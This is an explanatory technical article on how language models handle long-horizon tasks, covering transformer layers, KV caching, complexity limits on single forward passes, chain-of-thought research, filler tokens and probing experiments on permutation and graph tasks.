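# Long-horizon planning by a language model that has only its context window, written reasoning and a prompt it can rewrite

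## What the model has to work with

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. A chatbot runs the network repeatedly, adding one piece each time, until its reply is complete. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model therefore keeps nothing from one exchange to the next unless the earlier text is included in the input.

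Long tasks are awkward for a language model with fixed weights because it has only notes to rely on, whereas someone renovating a house over six months also has memory. The model can write out its reasoning as it works, and a surrounding program can let it replace its own prompt (the text it receives as input) with an updated account of where the task stands. How far it can plan this way depends on details of the network that are easy to get slightly wrong, especially what one run can pass to the next.

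### Tokens, layers and the loop

Models process text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a comma. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account in one call. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 36 layers and a context window of 131,072 tokens. Some newer models have much larger windows, such as the one million tokens that DeepSeek (2026) reports for its DeepSeek-V4 models.

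A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. It starts by looking up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (2,880 of them in gpt-oss-120b). Each layer in turn then revises these vectors. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer consists of an attention step followed by a feedforward step.

In the attention step, each position in the text collects information from itself and from the positions before it. The standard equations appear in Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. The layer multiplies every position's vector by three fixed matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. The weight that position p gives to position j is then

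weight(p, j) = softmax over j of (query at p · key at j / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer sums the values using these weights and adds the result to the vector at p. The feedforward step transforms each position's vector separately, with no exchange between positions. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one probability for each token in the vocabulary.

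The surrounding software now picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw that follows the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's input, M stands for the model together with the rule for picking a token, and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else happens when a model produces text. A ten-page proof and a one-word reply come out of the same loop, and the proof just takes more turns of it.

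### In what sense the model is stateless

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while working on a problem written on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The person can still solve the problem by writing down intermediate results. But the board may not show every calculation behind a word, and an observer may misread what is there.

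In practice, software stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache. Attention at a new position can use them directly, so the network redoes less work for each token than the analogy suggests if taken literally. The stored vectors contain a good deal that was never written down, such as partial results. So while a model is producing one continuous text, later positions have access to unwritten work from earlier ones.

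The model is still "stateless" because the network could recompute everything in the cache from the text. Each key and value is a fixed function of the tokens up to that position. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens by greedy decoding with and without the cache, and every token matched. The test is modest, but the conclusion follows from the equations and does not depend on model size. The one complication they report is in layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, where rebuilding the keys from saved vectors also requires each token's position within the window. A rerun over the whole text supplies that position.

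Serving software routinely relies on this. According to the survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), serving engines delete the cache of an inactive session to free memory and compute it again when the user returns. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced the vLLM serving engine, explains that the engine rebuilds the cache in one pass over the original prompt and the tokens generated so far. This can save a lot of memory, since a token is a single number, and Qasim and colleagues calculate that the cache for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, takes 136 kilobytes per token.

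If the model's output is sampled, an exact replay also needs the random numbers the software used. The rebuilt vectors match to the last digit only if the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order, which is why DeepSeek wrote special low-level routines for bit-for-bit reproducibility. Neither the random numbers nor the order of arithmetic gives the model any extra memory of the task.

If a program cuts a paragraph of reasoning from the prompt, the model also loses the partial results it computed at those positions but never wrote down, because it no longer has the tokens from which to recompute them. Deployed systems routinely make such cuts. For example, OpenAI instructs developers who use gpt-oss in multi-turn conversations to remove the model's reasoning from past turns, so the next reply starts from the earlier answers without the reasoning that led to them.

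### Results move only upward through the layers

The cache makes a layer's earlier work available only to the layers above it. Each layer reads what the layer below it produced, at its own position and at earlier ones. A result that first appears in layer 20 at one position can therefore influence layer 21 and above at the next position, but not layer 20 or below. It can reach those lower layers only by affecting which token the software appends, since that token enters the next pass at layer 1.

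Suppose a network keeps a running total of 7, 4, 9, 2 and 6, adding from left to right and writing nothing until the end. For simplicity, assume that each number is one token and that a layer can find the numbers it needs and do one addition. At the position of the 4, layer 1 can read the 7 and produce 11. At the position of the 9, layer 1 cannot add 9 to that 11, because it cannot use its own output as input. Layer 2 can do this addition and produce 20. Each further number requires another layer, so the answer, 28, first exists in layer 4. A network with three layers would get as far as 22.

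If the model writes each total as it goes, that total becomes an input token in the next pass, available to layer 1 like the original numbers. For example, after the model writes 11, layer 1 can add 9 to it in the next pass, and the model then writes 20.

| Addition | Result | First layer with the result, nothing written | First layer with the result, previous total written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
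| 7 + 4 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 + 9 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 + 2 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| 22 + 6 | 28 | 4 | 1 |

If the model writes down running totals, adding five hundred numbers takes more tokens than adding five, but no more layers. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes how the network outputs partial sums and loop counters as tokens, then takes them back in through the embedding layer, the lookup table at the bottom of the network. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider, and that only tokens the model produces and takes in again make it deeper. In a 36-layer network, a chain of 100 tokens can take a result through 3,600 layers in sequence.

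Addition allows shortcuts. A network could add 7 + 4 and 9 + 2 in the same layer and then combine the results, which reduces the count from four layers to three. Such shortcuts are harder to find when the effect of each step depends on the outcome of the previous one. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) uses such a task, a walk on a small grid with the moves "forward", "turn left" and "turn right". The effect of "forward" depends on which way the walker is facing after the earlier moves.

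One study compared a standard transformer with one altered so that every layer can attend to a mixture of all layers at earlier positions, including the top ones. On walks of 100 moves, the standard network reached 68% accuracy and the altered one 100%. On short programs that update three variables and include conditional statements, the scores were 33.7% and 99.1%, and doubling the standard network from 4 to 8 layers raised its score only to 47.4%. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the percentages don't predict what a current model would score. The comparison is still good evidence about the mechanism, because the main difference between the two designs is that lower layers in the standard network can't use what higher layers computed at earlier positions.

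Writing a result down loses information, though. One token from a vocabulary of 201,088 carries at most about 18 bits, whereas the vector it came from has 2,880 numbers. Later positions can still use that vector, but only in their higher layers, so their early layers are limited to what fits into the words.

### Planning, execution and long horizons

Planning means choosing the steps of a task and their order, and execution means carrying them out. The running total is all execution, because the list determines every step and the only difficulty is doing each one correctly without losing the place. Arranging six errands around the opening hours of six shops is mostly planning, even though the finished plan has only six lines. A model can fail at one and not the other, by making a mistake at step 40 of a sound plan or by correctly carrying out a plan that could never have worked.

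*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives a good definition of a long-horizon task: one that requires many actions in sequence, where later actions depend on what earlier ones observed, produced or decided. It distinguishes this from a task with a long input. For example, answering a question about one sentence in a 900-page novel may take only a step or two, while solving a puzzle that fits on a postcard can take a thousand moves.

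### Four conditions

How much a model can do depends on where it may write and what happens to the writing. Four conditions cover most published experiments.

| Condition | What the model writes before its answer | What carries over to the next call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Immediate answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2. Written reasoning | Intermediate steps, all inside one context window | Nothing, since there is only one call |
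| 3. Rewritten prompt | Intermediate steps, then notes for the next call | The notes, which a program puts into the next prompt |
| 4. Files and tools | The same, plus commands | The notes, plus whatever is on disk |

A model in condition 1, which answers immediately, still gets some of the benefit of condition 2 if its answer is a long plan. When writing a list of forty moves, the model reads each move back before it produces the next, so the list also serves as its working. If the answer is a single number, the model has only one pass in which to find it.

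Condition 2 adds a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out as tokens and then reads back. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures the effect on a deliberately simple execution task. Without a chain of thought, large models of that year, including Kimi K2 with its roughly one trillion parameters, failed once a single turn required more than about six steps. With a chain of thought, they managed significantly more. The context window limits the length of the reasoning, because the problem, the reasoning and the answer must all fit inside it.

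Condition 3 removes that limit in principle. It needs a harness, an ordinary program that builds each prompt, calls the model, and stores or discards the output. In the simplest version, the harness sends the model the task and the current notes. The model reasons, then ends with a new set of notes, which serves as the written state. The harness discards everything else and starts the next call from those notes. A partial result that the model never writes down can persist from token to token within a call, but it is lost when the call ends. The harness should only copy text, so that the experiment measures the model. A harness that also checks the steps or picks the next subtask is doing part of the planning.

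Most commercial coding agents work under condition 4, which differs from condition 3 more than it may seem. The agents that Belcak and colleagues tested issue commands in Bash, a language for controlling a computer, in an environment with files and programs. Models in this set-up lost little or no accuracy when the harness frequently replaced their history with a shorter text. Their performance on long software tasks did not collapse even when each context covered at most one action. These results are encouraging for condition 3 but don't settle much about it, because an agent without a disk has to keep everything in its notes. In condition 4, the half-finished code stays on disk whether or not the notes mention it, and the agent can run programs that do exact arithmetic or report mistakes.

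Strictly, the question of whether a language model can plan with nothing but text is about the first three conditions and about a pretrained model, meaning one trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Hardly anyone now uses such a model directly. DeepSeek pretrained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. It then trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a set goal. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists. OpenAI also followed pretraining with reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Models trained further to reason at length before they answer are known as thinking models, and most of the evidence on long tasks comes from them or from other models with some further training.

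Further training changes only the weights, so the loop and the upward flow through the layers are the same in both kinds of model. The text that the model writes for itself can change a great deal, although *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports the common observation that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning paths that the pretrained model already had. Even training does not automatically produce useful long reasoning. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that its smallest pretrained model, with 3 billion parameters, became verbose and repetitive when fine-tuned on a mixture that included long reasoning traces, and sometimes never stopped generating text. Training it to imitate the output probabilities of another reasoning model reduced the problem. A pretrained model without any such training does not habitually treat a prompt as an instruction. To get reasoning from it, an experimenter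 has to supply text that reasoning would naturally continue, such as a few worked solutions followed by a new problem.

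## Testing what the model can work out before it writes

A model must write out piece by piece whatever it can't work out in a single forward pass, so anyone who wants it to plan in text first needs to know how much it can do without writing. Complexity theorists have proved a limit on what one pass can compute, and current models fall well short of that limit on the tasks researchers have tried.

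### The limit set by the number of layers

The proof treats the network as a circuit. A Boolean circuit sends bits through gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve at one fixed depth, however long the input, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate may read any number of bits. The circuit can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let a shallow circuit count, so TC0 includes adding up a long list of numbers and deciding whether a digit occurs an odd number of times.

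A transformer has much the same structure, with a fixed stack of layers in which each position can read all earlier positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits in each stored value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. They attribute this limit to parallelism. Developers can train transformers at great scale because the hardware processes all positions at the same time, and any other architecture with that advantage will probably have a similar limit.

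Two kinds of problem probably lie outside TC0. One is finding the combined result of a long list of permutations, or rearrangements, of five or more objects. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) points out that order matters here, so a network can't just count how often each rearrangement occurs, as it could when adding numbers. The other is graph connectivity, which means deciding from a list of links between points whether any path joins two given points.

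Both claims need the word "probably" because they assume that certain complexity classes differ, which most complexity theorists expect but nobody has proved. Composing permutations is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Connectivity is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only logarithmically. If the links are one-way, the class is NL instead of L.

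A problem outside TC0 might still be easy in most cases. He and colleagues rule this out for one set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, known as A5. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then on long random lists from A5, a single pass can do no better than guess, with a 1 in 60 chance of being right, however the model is trained.

However, the theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, and it doesn't give a maximum list length for a particular model. A network can compose permutations in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and repeat until one permutation is left. A list of 131,072 permutations, one for each token in the context window of gpt-oss-120b, takes 17 rounds, and that model has 36 layers. So the theorem doesn't rule out a current model composing a long list in one pass, if training gave it the right weights.

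He and colleagues trained small networks on A5 and gave them the correct running result at every position, which is about as much help as training can offer. The networks tracked about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of elements they could track. Handling the elements strictly one after another would only have doubled that number. With ideal pairing, every extra layer could double it, so going from four layers to eight would multiply it by 16, far more than the networks achieved.

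The computation available within one pass can also be measured by counting the operations that must happen one after another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B at a length of 256,000 tokens. The bound is large because each layer consists of many small operations, and the true depth may be lower. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a related measure to a range of open-weight models and found that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

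### Where models stop in practice

Experiments without written reasoning find much lower limits. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open-weight models on a task with four lettered boxes. Given a starting arrangement and a list of swaps, the model must state which of 24 possible arrangements results. When they had to answer directly, the better models could partly handle two swaps, with accuracy in the Qwen3 family rising with size from 9% to 58%. At four or more swaps, every capable model was at chance. When the same models wrote out the arrangement after each swap, the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, was almost perfect at 24 swaps.

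Xin also tested versions of the Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained. The 14-billion-parameter one scored 51% on two swaps and 5% on four or more, but 98% on 24 swaps when it wrote out the steps. Further training therefore made little difference to the number of swaps at which the model failed.

The TC0 limit can't explain this, because a circuit of fixed depth can compose a list of any length when there are only four objects. He and colleagues found the same thing when they gave three problems stated in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3%, even on lists of four elements. Yet two of the three problems were in TC0, and one of those was just addition on a 60-hour clock. These models failed because their training had never produced a suitable shortcut. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* suggests one reason: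 transformers trained to compose permutations seem to learn a largely separate solution for each list length, so practice on short lists helps little with long ones.

On a planning task, models can work out somewhat more before they write. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre. The prompt lists the graph's links and names the point at the end of one branch, and the model must give the first point on that branch. All first steps look alike, so the model has to trace the branch back from its end.

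With its hidden reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, beat guessing on branches of up to five points, or seven when the prompt included solved examples. GPT-4o, a much older model, managed four without examples. A model passed a given length if it did detectably better than chance for any one of five numbers of branches, which is a generous criterion. These are very short plans, since a person can follow seven links with a finger in a few seconds.

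The same study tried to train this ability directly, rewarding only the right answer. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to handle branches of five points. Models trained on branches of six or more did no better than guessing, yet models trained on five could then handle branches of up to eight. Earlier work cited in the study had trained small transformers to search at least 15 steps by mixing short and long problems. So a model can search further in one pass than these models learned to, and the hard part is discovering the method from final answers alone. Models trained to write out the backward trace solved graphs of twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

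### Combining remembered facts

Much ordinary planning depends on facts the model learned in training, and the steps consist of looking them up. For example, to give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, a model has to find "Chandigarh" and then take its last letter. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the intermediate result, here "Chandigarh", the bridge.

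Models often fail two-hop questions even when they can answer both halves separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work on this gap and notes that the bridge, which is the answer to the first half, often appears inside the network but the higher layers don't use it. A possible explanation is that information only flows upward through the layers. If the bridge first appears in layer 30 and the weights that hold the second fact are in layer 20, the bridge appears too late for the model to look that fact up. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying vectors from late layers back into early ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

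The hops don't always happen in the order that account assumes. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that at the last token of a question, entities from later hops are often easier to read from the network than those from earlier hops, even in its lower layers. The wording of the question can apparently lead the network directly to the final answer. For a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, "Paris" is an obvious candidate whether or not the network has first found "France". A correct answer to a two-hop question is therefore weak evidence that the model carried out two steps.

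### Filler tokens and repeated questions

An experimenter can give the model more room to compute before it answers, without letting it write anything useful, by putting a row of dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. Tests on commercial models in 2023 found no benefit. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found clear gains in two large open-weight models, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

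| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements, or a similar pair of facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Last letter of a capital, or a similar two-hop question | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Short system of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots carry no information, so the benefit must come from the extra positions. At each one, every layer runs again, with access to the question and the earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues examined the model with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to a vector from an intermediate layer to show which token that vector makes most likely. On the addition task, the first fact was readable at the first few dots and the second slightly later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts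 were usually still readable, but the sum was missing.

The gain on the equations is surprisingly large, given that each quantity depends on the one before. The dots still aren't equivalent to written reasoning, because the experimenter fixes them in advance. Like any longer input, they allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. The logit lens results are consistent with this. The intermediate quantities appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, whereas in written reasoning each appeared just before the model wrote it.

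The theorem from He and colleagues covers any filler, including a repeat of the question. Repeating the question can help somewhat, because the model can use the whole question when it processes each word of the second copy, but only the preceding words when it processes the first. But the experimenter knows the repeated text in advance, as with other filler, so repeating it can't enable a model to do more than it could in one pass. In He and colleagues' test on A5, the Qwen3 models still performed at chance when given filler.

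Filler can also lower accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists of animals, fruits or colours cut one model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to almost nothing, partly because the model stopped giving its answers in the required form. In the zero-shot condition, the model scored zero with or without filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions from characters such as spaces and full stops, but more than 64 padding tokens badly hurt the performance of three of the four models. Filler is worth trying when a model can nearly do a task in one pass, but it won't help a model make a long plan if the model can't make a short one.

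### How far ahead the hidden states look

A model that can't complete a long computation in one pass might still have a plan for it. Its hidden states, the vectors inside the network, could contain the steps or even the final answer before the model writes its first line of reasoning. Several earlier studies reported signs of this, such as early hidden states that predicted the final answer.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a probe called Tele-Lens. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict something from hidden states. Tele-Lens uses the hidden state at one token of the reasoning to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning or the final answer. The researchers applied it on 12 tasks to Qwen3-32B and to a smaller model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks to make its reasoning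 short and steady.

On tasks that need many exact steps, the probe could predict the answer reliably only at the end of the model's reasoning. One example is Parity, which asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The smaller model counts the occurrences one at a time. After it had processed the second-to-last digit, the probe's accuracy was 51%, about chance. After the last digit, it was 97%. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 51% to 94% at the same point.

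On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often detect some information about the answer within the first few tokens. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to skip its reasoning, so they look more like a first impression than the result of a completed plan. When the probe predicted the upcoming reasoning, its five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell after that. Accuracy stayed higher only on tasks whose reasoning follows a repetitive pattern.

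Probes on early hidden states mostly predicted the length of the reasoning poorly. They did well only on Parity and on Subsum, which asks for the largest sum obtainable from a subsequence of a list of numbers. In both tasks the model works through the input item by item, so a longer list leads to longer reasoning. The probe therefore only had to pick up the length of the input, which is available before any planning starts.

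A third task, Cycle, removes that shortcut. In this graph connectivity problem, the prompt lists links that form either one large ring or two smaller ones, and the model must decide whether two points are connected. The length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are along the ring, which the length of the list doesn't show. The early predictions of length were unreliable on this task.

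Anthropic's work on rhyme seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 2025 the company found that a model writing verse chooses a rhyme word several words ahead, before it starts the line, and then writes the line to end with that word.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of target. When the model starts a new line of verse, the text already contains the sound to match and the subject of the poem, and one pass can check many candidate words against both at once. The answer to a Parity problem depends on a count that the model has to make first. A model can aim for a target early only if one pass can find it, which rules out results that take many dependent steps. Averages over eight tokens of mostly prose or arithmetic would also be a poor way to detect an occasional word chosen well in advance.

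The Parity result is also limited evidence about planning, because a model could have the whole plan, which is to go through the digits and count, without having the answer. The probe failed to find signs that the model had carried out the plan before writing. The probe's weak predictions of length on Cycle and of upcoming tokens elsewhere are more direct evidence about plans, and they suggest that the model mostly works out its steps as it goes.

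A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it, as with the length of the input in Parity. When a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe couldn't learn to read, or spread over several positions when the probe reads only one. The failure on Parity is fairly convincing because the same probe read the answer almost perfectly one digit later. The failure on length is less convincing because, on most tasks, the probe isn't known to work at any point.

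To find out whether a model uses what its hidden states contain, researchers have to change them. Brauer and colleagues used pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". They took the cached vectors at the dots from one question and put them into the run for the other. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. The vectors at the dots therefore affect the result, though the model also relies on other positions.

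### Finding the breaking point

A reader with access to a model can measure its limit in an afternoon. The task should be one in which each step depends on the last, guessing is easy to allow for, and the answer is a single token. One that works is to follow a ball through five boxes. Each rule moves the contents of every box, as in these two:

- Rule 1: 1→3, 2→5, 3→4, 4→1, 5→2
- Rule 2: 1→2, 2→4, 3→5, 4→3, 5→1

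A ball that starts in box 1 moves to box 3 and then to box 5. A short program can generate random rules and compute the right answers. Five boxes are better than four because, as far as anyone knows, following a ball through five is outside TC0, so no fixed-depth shortcut will work at every length.

The prompt should name the starting box before the rules, so that the network can begin tracking the ball as it processes them. It should include a few solved examples, which a purely pretrained model needs to recognise the task, and end just before the answer. The experimenter then caps the output at one token. Some published tests allow a few more, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that a model that generates m tokens has made m forward passes. The experimenter should also switch off a thinking model's reasoning, since a cap on the visible answer may not prevent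 hidden reasoning.

It makes sense to start with problems that use one rule and go up through 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 rules, with 200 problems at each length. Guessing gives 20%, so with 200 problems a score above about 26% is unlikely to be luck. If the model fails with one rule, it probably hasn't understood the format, and there is nothing to learn from testing it on longer problems.

Longer lists of rules also make the prompt longer, which could itself lower accuracy. To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of steps, the experimenter can put 16 rules in every prompt and ask where the ball is after rule 1, rule 2 and so on. If accuracy still falls after the same number of rules, the number of dependent steps is the cause. The experimenter should also run the same problems with 50 dots before the answer, and again with the cap removed and the model told to write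 the ball's position after each rule. If the model writes every position and still fails at the same number of rules, it is having trouble reading or applying them.

The breaking point may be higher or lower for other material, but it gives a starting value for how much the model should work out in each written step. If accuracy collapses at four rules, the model should record the ball's position after every one or two rules.

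## Having the model reason in writing

A model that loses track of the ball after three or four rules can usually follow it much further if it writes down the ball's position after each rule, because each written position goes back in at layer 1. Researchers were using this effect before anyone had a theory of it.

### From scratchpads to chain of thought

In 2021, large language models could write simple programs but struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was at least partly because the models had to do the whole calculation in one forward pass. They had models write the intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and finally the answer, 86.

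The researchers trained models with up to 1 billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to do this, and the larger ones also had some success with nine and ten digits. Without a scratchpad, even the largest model failed.

They also gave a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 20.1% when the examples included the working. So a pretrained model can benefit from writing out its working without further training, though it still got most answers wrong. On short Python programs the score rose from 11% to 26.5%, but only after they relaxed the scoring, because the model kept giving the final value under the wrong variable name.

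Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "chain of thought" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When they put eight examples with the reasoning written out in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, it achieved the best result at the time on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training and a separate program to check its answers. They found that the ability to reason this way appears only in sufficiently large models.

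*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites two surprising results: the instruction "let's think step by step" helps even without examples, and examples help even when their reasoning contains mistakes. Writing steps at all seems to matter at least as much as what the examples teach the model.

### How many steps are enough

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the main theoretical results on how much expressive power a chain of thought adds, depending on how the chain's length grows with the input length, n.

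| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which need very little working memory |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and some other problems |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

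A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each string once, from left to right. Following a ball through five boxes is a task of this kind, because the machine needs only one state for each box. One written step per rule is therefore enough to track the ball, however long the list.

The positive results come from constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to find the symbol the machine last wrote in the current cell. To establish the limits, Merrill and Sabharwal instead worked out how much time and memory a Turing machine would need to imitate the transformer.

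These results all assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The construction also needs three idealisations. Attention must divide its weight equally among the positions it selects and give none to the rest. Each position must attend only to earlier positions, not itself. The network must also be able to normalise selected parts of a vector, whereas standard designs normalise the whole vector. The limits hold with or without the last two changes, so they are a more reliable guide to real models.

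Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can. Their network writes the output of one gate per token. To compute "B and not A", for example, it first writes "not A", then reads that token with B and writes the final value. Each number in the network needs only a fixed number of bits, and the vectors grow only with the logarithm of the input length. However, the theorem allows a different network for each input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the vectors that mark each position.

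A very short chain adds little because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. If the model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can work through them all, find the one the model would have written and output its answer. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input length n, the number of possible chains grows polynomially, and a circuit of fixed depth can still cover them all. For networks that use fixed-point numbers, Li and colleagues proved that a model with such a chain cannot solve problems outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved a looser limit, could not name any reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

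Much less is known about the fewest steps a given problem needs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists results for transformers in which each attention head reads exactly one position. These transformers need a number of steps at least proportional to n to compute parity, multiply or find a median. The minimums may not apply to real models, because their attention can average over many positions, which makes counting easier.

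### A serial problem worked through

Suppose the five boxes start with one ball each, from A in box 1 to E in box 5, and the question is where each ball ends up. As before, rule 1 moves the contents of boxes 1 to 5 to boxes 3, 5, 4, 1 and 2, and rule 2 moves them to boxes 2, 4, 5, 3 and 1. Sequences of these two rules can produce all 120 arrangements of the balls. The working for the list 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 is as follows.

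| Step | Rule | Boxes of A, B, C, D, E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 5 4 1 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 1 3 2 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 2 5 4 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 5 2 1 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 1 4 2 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 3 1 5 4 |

To write each digit, the model has to find the ball's box in the line above, find the next rule and look up where that rule sends the box. This takes the same few layers at step 6,000 as at step 6.

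If each digit and each line break is one token, every step takes six tokens, so working through six rules takes 36 and working through a thousand takes 6,000. Each rule also takes up about two tokens in the prompt, for its number and a comma. A window of 131,072 tokens therefore has room for about 16,000 rules, provided the model makes no mistakes. Writing the step number and the rule on each line uses more tokens but makes it easier for the model to keep its place. If the question is only about ball A, the model can leave out the other four balls and write two tokens per step.

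This chain is much shorter than the one in Li and colleagues' proof because a real network can do a whole table lookup in one pass, while a Boolean circuit needs many gates.

Permutations can be combined in pairs, so a network with enough layers could in principle combine them without writing out intermediate results. In repeated squaring, the task is to square a number, divide by a fixed number, keep the remainder, and repeat. This seems to allow no such shortcut, at least when the divisor is large and its factors are unknown. Starting from 5 with a divisor of 97, the results are 25, 43, 6, 36, 35 and 61. If each number is a single token, each squaring takes two tokens, including a separator.

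Li and colleagues trained small networks on both tasks. Without a chain, accuracy on permutations was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. A chain also provides more information during training, which might have explained the improvement, so they trained other networks to predict the same running results without reading them back. Only the networks that wrote and reread the results did well on permutations. On repeated squaring, a single-layer network was enough when it had a chain. This is weaker evidence that the task is serial than the general conjecture would suggest, because the divisors were primes below 1,000, for which mathematicians know shortcuts.

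### What training finds

The theorems show that some setting of the weights can solve a problem with a given number of steps, but not that training will find it. In networks without written reasoning, He and colleagues found a clear case of this gap. A fixed-depth circuit can solve the task for A4 × Z5, one of their groups of rearrangements, yet their small networks reached only 25% accuracy on sequences of 128 elements. The networks had learned the part of the task that counting can solve and guessed the rest.

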